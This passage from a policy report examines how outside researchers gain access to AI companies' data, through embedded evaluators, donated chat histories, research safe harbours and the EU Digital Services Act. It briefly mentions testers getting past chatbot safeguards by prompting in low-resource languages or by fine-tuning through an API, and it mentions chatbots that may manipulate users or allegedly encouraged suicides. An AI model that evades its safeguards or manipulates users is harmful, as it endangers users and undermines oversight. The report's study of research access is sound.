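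The social ties are harder to weigh because they could make METR's staff more lenient but also help them understand what they are reviewing. METR criticised Anthropic's report in October and disclosed the redactions in November, so its published reviews don't look like the work of a captured evaluator. A milder bias would be difficult to see from outside, since an evaluator might simply drop a question that it expects the company to resent.

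An evaluator who refuses payment from a company still depends on it for permission to do the next assessment. Transluce's pilot should end around mid-January 2027, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment with "broader and deeper" access early that year, on terms that the two sides have not finalised. So Transluce may have to write a frank report about OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next assessment. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted report. That committee is more independent than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of the organisation that owns the secrets.

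Employees who talk to evaluators have more to lose. By October, OpenAI had dismissed researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, an accusation they deny. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued that the firings expose the dangers of self-policing (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Fortune, 12 October). Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and whether they had permission. Every company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, including against people with good intentions. But the case gives OpenAI's remaining staff reason to be cautious, even in conversations the company has approved. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would protect both the staff and the company.

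### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which develops standards for outside evaluation, had set out conditions for such arrangements before the autumn's agreements existed. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would themselves benefit from better terms. The letter asks for:

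- evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings;
- several organisations with different expertise, who are free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited in time and restricted to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property;
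- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

OpenAI does best on the second condition, with four organisations working on different problems. By Transluce's own description, it falls short on the last. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models also goes beyond what the third condition allows, because it covers all results, including those that would not reveal a secret. The ban matters because the most capable models are often those a company has not released. Transluce can study at least one such model for the benefit of OpenAI and the committee, but the public will hear only about models already on the market.

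Anthropic comes closer on access, at least for METR. Most of the evidence redacted in November is harder to judge against the Forum's third condition. The letter would allow redactions to protect intellectual property only for "critical interests", and outsiders can't tell whether each redaction met that test. METR could help by rating the redactions publicly, as it did in 2025.

None of the published terms seems to provide the funding guarantee in the fourth condition. Donations give METR some protection, since Anthropic can end METR's access but not its income. A company could still punish an unwelcome report by inviting a different evaluator next time.

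### What embedding reveals about public use

OpenAI describes its first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". METR's work at Anthropic has focused on similar subjects. The four break-ins happened in tests, and the figures on AI use that METR examined were for Anthropic's own research. Internal use is a kind of deployment, but how AI specialists at a company use a chatbot is a poor guide to how teachers, patients or lonely people use one.

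Some of the findings will still be relevant to the public. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. If those tests miss manipulative behaviour, it could also go undetected in the version that hundreds of millions of people use. But even a perfect review of the tests would not show how often ChatGPT manipulates its users or what happens to them afterwards.

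Embedded evaluators could look into such questions if their agreements allowed it, for example by asking whether the company has studied its heaviest users, what it found, and whether it changed the product as a result. The Forum's letter includes significant incidents of real-world harm among the things evaluators should assess. It also accepts exceptions for sensitive customer data, so evaluators with access like an employee's would not automatically see people's conversations. To study those, they would need users' consent or one of the privacy methods that other researchers rely on.

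The few organisations that the companies have embedded so far also specialise mainly in model behaviour, whereas a study of loneliness needs people who can survey users and follow them for months. The Forum and Transluce want embedding to add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

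## Research without the company's consent

Researchers who have no current agreement with a company can test its public product, collect material automatically, or ask users to share copies of their own conversations. They don't need the company's approval for any of this, but the company can often obstruct them.

### Test accounts and automated collection

A researcher can use a test account to pose as a particular kind of user. The joint studies of ChatGPT left out minors, but an outsider can write to a chatbot as a lonely 14-year-old and record the replies. A program can then repeat the conversation hundreds of times, change one detail such as the age, and rerun the test after the chatbot is updated.

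*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders have found by testing released systems. Some testers got past a model's safeguards by writing in a language with little training data, and others removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the model through the company's API. Such tests can't show how often real users run into a flaw, and outsiders can't always tell which part of the product they are testing. If a chatbot doesn't answer, a filter may have caught the prompt, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the reply.

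Automated collection is more useful for studying social media than chatbots, because many social media posts are public and EU law gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that chatbot conversations are private. A program can therefore collect little from a chatbot besides the answers to the researcher's own prompts.

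### Donated chat histories

Users in the EU can request their chat histories under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a ChatGPT export contains both sides of each conversation, the time of each message and the model that generated each reply. Researchers can use the model names as a partial substitute for the company's version records.

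*Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited its 300 donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days and received $5 for donating them. Their histories covered 714 days on average, compared with 333 for similarly active WildChat users, and their conversations had more than twice as many turns. Most WildChat users had only one conversation. The donors wrote many of their messages before they heard of the study, so they had less reason to behave differently for the researchers.

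Researchers can use long conversation histories to see how individuals change, which they can't do with the totals companies publish. The share of conversations in which donors followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and donors did this noticeably more often after the release of GPT-4o. Longer conversations offer more chances to follow a suggestion, so conversation length may explain part of the rise.

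The donors also answered a survey, so this method could address the loneliness question without a company's help. Researchers could identify heavy users from their histories and survey them repeatedly, but they could not find out how lonely those users had been before the first survey.

The main weakness of data donation is self-selection. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. The researchers invited those 767 to a follow-up and received 425 histories, equal to 15% of the original 2,884 people. People with embarrassing conversations are probably the least willing to donate, and they can delete some of those conversations before requesting a copy of their history.

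Small samples also miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. With 700 million users, that is 700,000 people, but a random sample of 300 donors would have a 74% chance of including none of them ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$). Researchers would need about 3,000 donors for a 95% chance of including at least one. At $5 each, that would cost only $15,000, but one case is not enough to study what harmed users have in common.

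Half of the donors for *Bowling with ChatGPT* lived in the United States, where people generally can't rely on the GDPR. They presumably used a download function that OpenAI offers more widely than EU law requires. So donation outside Europe may still depend on a company's choices.

Researchers can also get conversation histories through an intermediary. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays users who opt in. It could therefore study two rival products, which an agreement with one company would not have allowed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, offer a browser extension that records conversations with open models as they happen. Users can click a button to withhold any conversation. This is fairer to them than asking for everything, but they know that the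 extension is recording, and researchers may lose the most sensitive exchanges.

Consent is difficult even when people volunteer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, which protected donors' identities but meant that nobody could have a history deleted later. The team that collected the 425 histories kept a link through a coded identifier, but its follow-up consent form mentioned "prior research records" without specifying that these included ChatGPT histories. Donors also cannot consent for the friends and former partners who appear in their conversations.

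### How researchers have lost access

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook called this unauthorised scraping and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which it had also raised in negotiations with Social Science One. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. The volunteers had consented to what was a kind of data donation, but their consent did not protect the researchers from losing their accounts. A GDPR request is harder to block, because the user obtains the data directly and the researcher doesn't need an account.

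Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in February 2023, without having to accuse anyone of breaking its rules. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, report that researchers then had to pay $100 a month for 10,000 posts. Many projects stopped abruptly, and so did Botometer, a popular research tool for spotting automated accounts. Twitter also closed a programme for academics that it had started two years earlier.

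In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. It had launched a replacement, the Meta Content Library, nine months earlier. The library is free, but applicants must belong to an eligible institution and apply through a consortium based at the University of Michigan. Burnat and Davidson consider the consortium an extra barrier. Longpre and colleagues see the university's role in giving access to Meta's data as a model for AI companies, because an outside body reviews the applicants. The arrangement reduces Meta's influence over who gets access, but people without an eligible institution cannot apply, and Meta still decides what the library contains.

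The clearest case at an AI company involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen tested it, and he and Gary Marcus reported a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open new accounts. These details come from a paper by Longpre and colleagues, including Southen.

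Longpre and colleagues also know of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but they give no details in order to protect the researchers. As a result, outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were justified. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but the unpredictable risk of suspension can still deter people who need the same account for other work. They report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder tests, such as ones that produce text rather than shocking images.

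### Legal risks in the United States

Suspension is the most likely penalty, but a company can also sue. Its terms of service usually prohibit jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and a user who breaks the terms may be breaking a contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. It is unclear how this applies to someone who uses a valid account to get forbidden answers. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

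The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also may not cover a test for racial bias, which isn't obviously security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

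Copyright law creates another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful output, but the US Copyright Office refused it in October 2024. The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, said the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

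The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office did not think three common techniques violated Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send prompts. Researchers can cite this if a company threatens them under that section, but it doesn't protect them against claims under the computer-misuse law or for breach of contract. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal. The office is now considering requests for the next three-year period, which starts in October 2027.

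### Safe harbours for researchers

"Safe harbour" can mean either protection for researchers who test a system or protection for companies that share damaging data.

Longpre and colleagues reviewed how well the policies of seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) protected researchers. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account, and not research on hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper, though the exact scope remained unclear.

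The paper proposes that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow set rules, such as respecting users' privacy, reporting flaws promptly and keeping dangerous details confidential, usually for 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by having universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue can still close an account.

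One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what someone had actually done, so a person who broke the rules would not qualify. That works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company often has to decide quickly whether to stop someone who appears to be seeking instructions for a weapon. Approving researchers in advance would help, but someone would again have to choose them. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for tests of image generators because producing certain images can be a crime whatever the purpose.

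More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the proposal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering researchers free API credits, typically worth up to about $1,000, but that their standard usage policies still applied. A researcher could therefore lose their account for using the credits on a test those policies prohibited.

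In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers attempts to bypass safeguards and research on unintended outputs. A company that adopts it can't decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. These terms fix two of the problems that Longpre and colleagues identified. But adoption is voluntary, the safe harbour doesn't add to the products a company allows people to test, and it mainly protects researchers from legal action rather than suspensions.

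CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their own security research programmes. OpenAI selects and commissions members of its testing network. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing, and it defines good-faith research as a search for reportable vulnerabilities. Meta now pays for reports of flaws related to catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such payments encourage useful work, but the company still decides which flaws it wants reported.

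*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) put the case to American lawmakers, but the main changes since then have been voluntary. Even a strong statute of this kind would have limited reach. It might have helped the New York University team, but not the researchers who relied on Twitter's free API or on CrowdTangle. They lost access to the data, but nobody had threatened to punish them.

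### Safe harbours for companies

The other kind of safe harbour is for companies that fear their logs will be used as evidence against them. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies with high-risk AI products share three streams of data: usage records with added noise, traces of how the system produced its outputs, and details of each model version. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under nondisclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

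Strauss and colleagues compare this with the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file when they notice possible crimes. In one sentence about safe harbours, they write that companies are compelled to share and researchers are protected when they probe, which conflates the two kinds of protection. The banking rules contain no provisions for outside researchers and differ from the proposal in other ways.

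| Question | Banks' suspicious activity reports | Proposed sharing of AI records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to share? | Yes, with penalties for failing to report | Strauss and colleagues mention both compulsion and incentives |
| Whose conduct is at issue? | Usually a customer's | The company's own product |
| Who receives the information? | A federal agency | Academics, auditors and regulators |
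| What does immunity cover? | Civil claims over reports made in good faith | Not specified |
| Is it secret? | Yes, even the existence of a report | No, since academics would publish findings |

The secrecy rule can't carry over to research, because research that nobody may mention doesn't help the public. Without secrecy, sharing is riskier for a company, since lawyers can read the published paper.

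The most important difference is that a chatbot company would want immunity for harm done by its own product, whereas a bank's immunity mainly protects it from customers who object to being reported. Lawsuits already seek to hold OpenAI, Google and other companies responsible for suicides that their chatbots allegedly encouraged. If sharing the relevant logs gave a company immunity from such claims, it could protect itself by giving the logs to a university, and the families of those who died would lose their chance of compensation.

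Lawmakers could limit the immunity to the act of sharing. Users could then not sue over researchers' access to properly protected records, but they could still sue over the harm itself and obtain the original logs through the court. The company would still have most of its reason for secrecy, because those users' lawyers could learn from a published study exactly which logs to request. The broader the immunity, the more companies might share and the more injured users could lose. Secrecy can also hurt users, who may never learn that a chatbot harmed other people in the same way. A narrow immunity still seems the better choice because it preserves injured users' rights, even if it persuades fewer companies to share.

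The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may be a closer precedent. It gave American organisations broad protection from liability for sharing information for cybersecurity purposes. But that information often concerns an attack by someone else, so a company has less reason to withhold it than to withhold records of its own chatbot's failures.

Neither kind of safe harbour entitles a researcher to a company's private records. Researchers are protected only when they test a product they can already access. Protecting companies removes one reason for them to refuse a request for records, but they can still cite trade secrets or cost, or ignore the request. Banks file their reports because the law requires them to, and immunity without that duty would let companies decide whether to share their records.

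## The European Union's right of access for researchers

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two rights of access to data from very large online services. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which are available only to vetted researchers, whose projects a national regulator has approved. Paragraph 12 covers data already publicly accessible on the service, such as posts. A service counts as very large once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated it.

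The right to non-public data was due to start in February 2024, but it depended on detailed rules that did not come into force until 29 October 2025. These rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), are usually called the delegated act. The table compares the two rights and is based mainly on the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

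| | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Individual users' histories, moderation records, results of A/B tests | Posts, product listings |
| Who can apply | Members of a research organisation | Also researchers at other nonprofits |
| Who decides | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base | The company |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks and what companies do about them | Studying systemic risks |
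| Duty to publish | Yes, free of charge | None |

Because chatbot conversations are private, research on chatbots depends almost entirely on paragraph 4.

### Who can apply and for what

Researchers apply for one project at a time. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, that they need all the data they request, and that the project serves one of the permitted purposes. A nonprofit can qualify as a research organisation if it does scientific research in the public interest. Researchers can be based outside the EU, as the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin points out, but they must study risks within it.

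The Act has no definition of systemic risk. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, list the four categories it names:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to democratic processes, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

A study of whether chatbots make heavy users lonelier would fit the last category. A study like that of Chatterji and colleagues would be harder to justify, because helping people write emails poses none of these risks. In a research partnership, the company and the researchers can agree to study any question.

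The European Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw and did, how the company moderates content, and what it learned from testing new features. Each company also has to publish a catalogue of its data, and researchers can request data that is not in it. The catalogues should help with a problem from the Meta election study, in which the academics had to know what to ask for, but they don't help much yet. In a keynote in September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

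### From application to data

The procedure for non-public data has five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator) where the company has its EU base or to the coordinator in the researcher's own EU country. The latter can only give an opinion.
2. The coordinator at the company's base has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the form of access, and the dates on which access starts and ends.
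3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it doesn't have access to the data, or sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It also has to propose an alternative.
4. The coordinator decides on the changes within 15 days.
5. If the company disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The company pays. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands.

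If everyone used all the time allowed, these steps would take about 33 weeks, not counting extensions or court cases.

The delegated act limits a company's ability to refuse access on grounds of confidentiality. A chatbot company could call almost all its usage records confidential, but commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal. They can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work in a secure environment. The coordinator also has to consider how likely and serious the harm from access would be, and whether the conditions already prevent it.

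Vetted researchers are better protected than those who studied pymetrics, because the company can't cancel their access. Only the coordinator can end it early, and only after finding that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. The company also has to provide any codebooks and changelogs that researchers need to understand the data. Such a duty might have revealed Facebook's emergency changes during the 2020 election much sooner.

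The rules on publication are less clear. The Act gives companies no right to review a paper, but coordinators must consider any proposed nondisclosure agreement between the researcher and the company when they set the conditions of access. Companies could regain publication review through such an agreement, so the wording of the first agreements will be important.

The procedure also includes no independent check that the company's data are complete, so an error like Facebook's missing users could happen again. But a company that deliberately withheld data a coordinator had requested would break the law, not just a promise. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators decide on applications and the Commission is responsible for making companies comply. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide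 annual turnover.

### The first applications

Halil and colleagues tested the right in 2024 by sending requests to the coordinators of all 27 member states. They received no meaningful data, which is unsurprising because the delegated act did not exist yet. One authority said it could not accept a request that wasn't in its national language.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of algorithms, applied as soon as the delegated act came into force. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google to read the AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the results. News sites depend on those visits, so AlgorithmWatch sees a risk to media pluralism.

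The request shows the limits of outside testing. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes tests from September 2025 in which several summaries named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, although he had already left office. Anyone can find such mistakes by searching, but only Google's records can show how many people stopped clicking on links. Even those records might not show that the summaries were the cause, because people may click less when they have a simple question, with or without a summary. If Google tested the summaries on some users first, those results would be better evidence of the summaries' effect, and researchers can request them too.

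AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German coordinator, but the Irish coordinator must decide on it because Google has its EU base in Ireland. In early September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access for this investigation. However, they link to the announcement of the request, and less than two weeks later Weller said that coordinators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4). AlgorithmWatch therefore probably did not have access. By then its request was more than ten months old, and it is unclear whether the regulators had rejected it or were still considering it.

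Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media companies, though some concerned AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained access by then, but that a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting it. The standard 80 working days had run out for practically all 49 applications by the time Weller spoke on 16 September. There were still no reports of an approval in early December, when the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, issued the third version of its guidance (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

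Bruns reports that the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, which tracks applications under both paragraphs, has recorded a few successful ones. If Weller was right, these must all be for public data.

A company receives a reasoned request only after a coordinator has approved the researcher. No application has yet reached that stage, so companies can't be blamed directly for the lack of approvals.

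### Why one application failed

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their own application for data was rejected. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They requested TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, where hidden paid promotion and political livestreams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, so the subject was clearly relevant.

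The Irish regulator rejected the three researchers' application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. One failure was a formality: all three worked full-time at universities, but their proof was not in one of the regulator's official languages. Other failures were more substantial. The team had not said enough about data security, why it needed so much data, or how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

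Two members of the team had taken part in a European pilot project on how to use Article 40, so researchers without such experience are unlikely to find applying easier. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance, and they wrote the application as if for a research grant. They now see applying as a legal procedure that should involve a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officer from the start. They also defend the strict conditions, because the data could reveal some of the most serious weaknesses in European society.

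The regulators have a hard task too. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Matheson points out that they have to assess a company's confidentiality concerns, judge whether a project would help people understand a systemic risk, and supervise researchers after granting access. Much of this work falls on Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). OpenAI files its reports under the Act through an Irish company, so applications about ChatGPT will presumably go to Ireland as well.

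### The dispute over what counts as data

Even an approved researcher may have to argue about what "data" means, because neither the Act nor the delegated act defines it. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined ten submissions to the Commission that covered 15 of the designated services. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that companies shouldn't have to create new data for researchers.

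These differences would matter a great deal for chatbots. Conversations are text, so if "data" meant only numbers, a researcher might learn how often people talk to ChatGPT but not what about. If Meta's view prevailed, OpenAI would have to pick out conversations about self-harm only if it had already labelled them. It would not have to run a classifier over its records to find them. The delegated act gives Meta some support, because a company can cite the non-existence of data as a reason not to provide them. But the researcher could then ask for the conversations and run a classifier in a secure environment. The delegated act's examples of data also go beyond numbers to include users' comments and archives of moderated content.

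The companies' catalogues reflect the same disagreement. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs. The clothing retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation.

Requests for conversations would raise a harder privacy problem, because most of the people in them never agreed to take part in research. Facebook used to argue that EU data protection law barred it from giving Social Science One individual records. The delegated act largely removes that argument. A reasoned request creates a legal obligation, which entitles the company to hand over the personal data specified in the request, including sensitive data such as health information. The researchers still need their own legal basis for using the data and must show that their request is proportionate.

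It is hard to predict how much intimate text a coordinator will consider proportionate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, included no section on researchers' access in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September. The guidelines cover such matters as advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors. They require coordinators and data protection authorities to consult each other where their work overlaps, so the limits will probably emerge case by case.

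### Whether ordinary chats are covered

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine. It qualifies because it can search the web, and 159.1 million people in the EU use that function.

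Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, including most of those relevant to research on loneliness. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the right of access covers these conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but its decision does not appear to separate search from chat.

The case of Snapchat suggests that plain chat may fall outside the designation. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not for its private messages, although both are in the same app. However, the Act requires companies to assess the risks of their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as such a system. Vetted researchers' right of access would then extend to chat, because they can study the risks that companies have to assess.

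The argument for including chat seems stronger for ChatGPT than it would be for Snapchat, where people write the messages to each other. ChatGPT writes answers both with and without a search, often in the same conversation. Suppose a user describes feeling hopeless over ten messages and ChatGPT then looks up a crisis line. A researcher who received only the search could learn almost nothing about how ChatGPT had handled the situation.

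If a coordinator accepted the broad reading and OpenAI did not, the dispute would probably go to court, because neither of the two grounds for changing a request covers this disagreement. A narrow reading would still let researchers study how ChatGPT selects news sources or answers questions about elections, but it would exclude much of what they most need to know about ChatGPT's effects on mental health.

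The designation also requires publishing an archive of advertisements. OpenAI announced last summer that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Researchers could use the archive to see which advertisements ran, but not whether they affected what people bought.

### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertising archive was not transparent enough. It also found that researchers could no longer get data independently and that X's own application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines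 X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The fine did not restore access immediately. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties and gave it six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports. The investigation had taken two years, so even if X keeps to the plan, the remedy will come more than three years after the investigation began.

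The EU's General Court may also overturn the decision. X, its affiliate X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk each filed a case against it in February 2026 (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X before the court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission says it has a solid case. The ruling will be the court's first on a fine under the Act and could affect how firmly the Commission enforces researchers' rights against other American companies, including OpenAI.

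Researchers can also seek access to data through national courts, but companies can contest those cases and bring their own. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) refer to X's challenge to a German decision that would force it to share data with researchers. They also mention a lawsuit that X brought against a group monitoring hate speech and lost in 2024. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, representatives of some other platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and nonprofits, which few university legal departments are equipped to handle.

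### Which problems time may solve

The usual reply to complaints about Article 40 is that the system is new, which is a fair answer to some of them. The first applicants had little guidance and no successful application to copy, and regulators had no precedents. Social Science One and the Meta election study were also slow, even with the company's consent.

Pierri and colleagues suggest speeding up the process with measures such as sorting datasets by sensitivity and using standard data-sharing agreements, so that each team doesn't have to negotiate everything from scratch. But if coordinators still haven't approved anyone by late 2027, it will be hard to attribute the delay to inexperience.

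Better guidance will only partly reduce the burden on applicants. They still need to assess the risks to people's privacy and have security measures that meet international standards. A team that wants to compare two companies has to apply separately for each. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants but need money to apply for data. Well-funded universities will therefore have an advantage.

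This creates a different selection effect from the one in research partnerships. A regulator that rejects an application for poor data security has no stake in whether the product looks good, so its refusals reduce the number of studies without obviously favouring the company. But outsiders can't easily check this, because coordinators only have to publish an overview of the requests they approve. They could fix this by also publishing rejections, with the researchers' names removed.

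The size threshold will remain a problem even as regulators gain experience. ChatGPT is the only general-purpose chatbot that the Commission has designated in its own right. Researchers can also request data on AI features of other designated services, as AlgorithmWatch did with Google Search. But a companion chatbot with fewer than 45 million users in the EU could do serious harm and still not be covered. Companies like pymetrics, which sell AI to employers or hospitals, are not covered either.

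Article 40 also does not let researchers make a company run an experiment. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, companies suggested that researchers could state their hypotheses and let the companies test them. This would bring back the "independence by permission" that Wagner criticised at Meta. Access to the results of past A/B tests is a partial substitute. For example, if OpenAI tested a warmer personality for ChatGPT on some users, a vetted researcher could request the results to see whether those users spent more time with it. But the results could not show whether the users became lonelier unless OpenAI had measured loneliness.

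## Powers of regulators and courts, and proposals to back agreements with law

Vetted researchers have to apply for data under Article 40 and wait, but a regulator investigating a chatbot company can order it to answer questions, and a judge can order it to hand over users' conversations. Officials and lawyers collect this material to enforce the law or win a case, and others learn little from it. Several proposals would create a legal duty to provide the access that outsiders now have to negotiate.

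### The EU AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91 it can demand a company's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can do so through an API or other means, such as access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

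The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give an academic deep access to the model. But the Commission would set the question, and everyone involved in enforcement has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The experts' work could lead to a fine or a change in the product without the public seeing the evidence.

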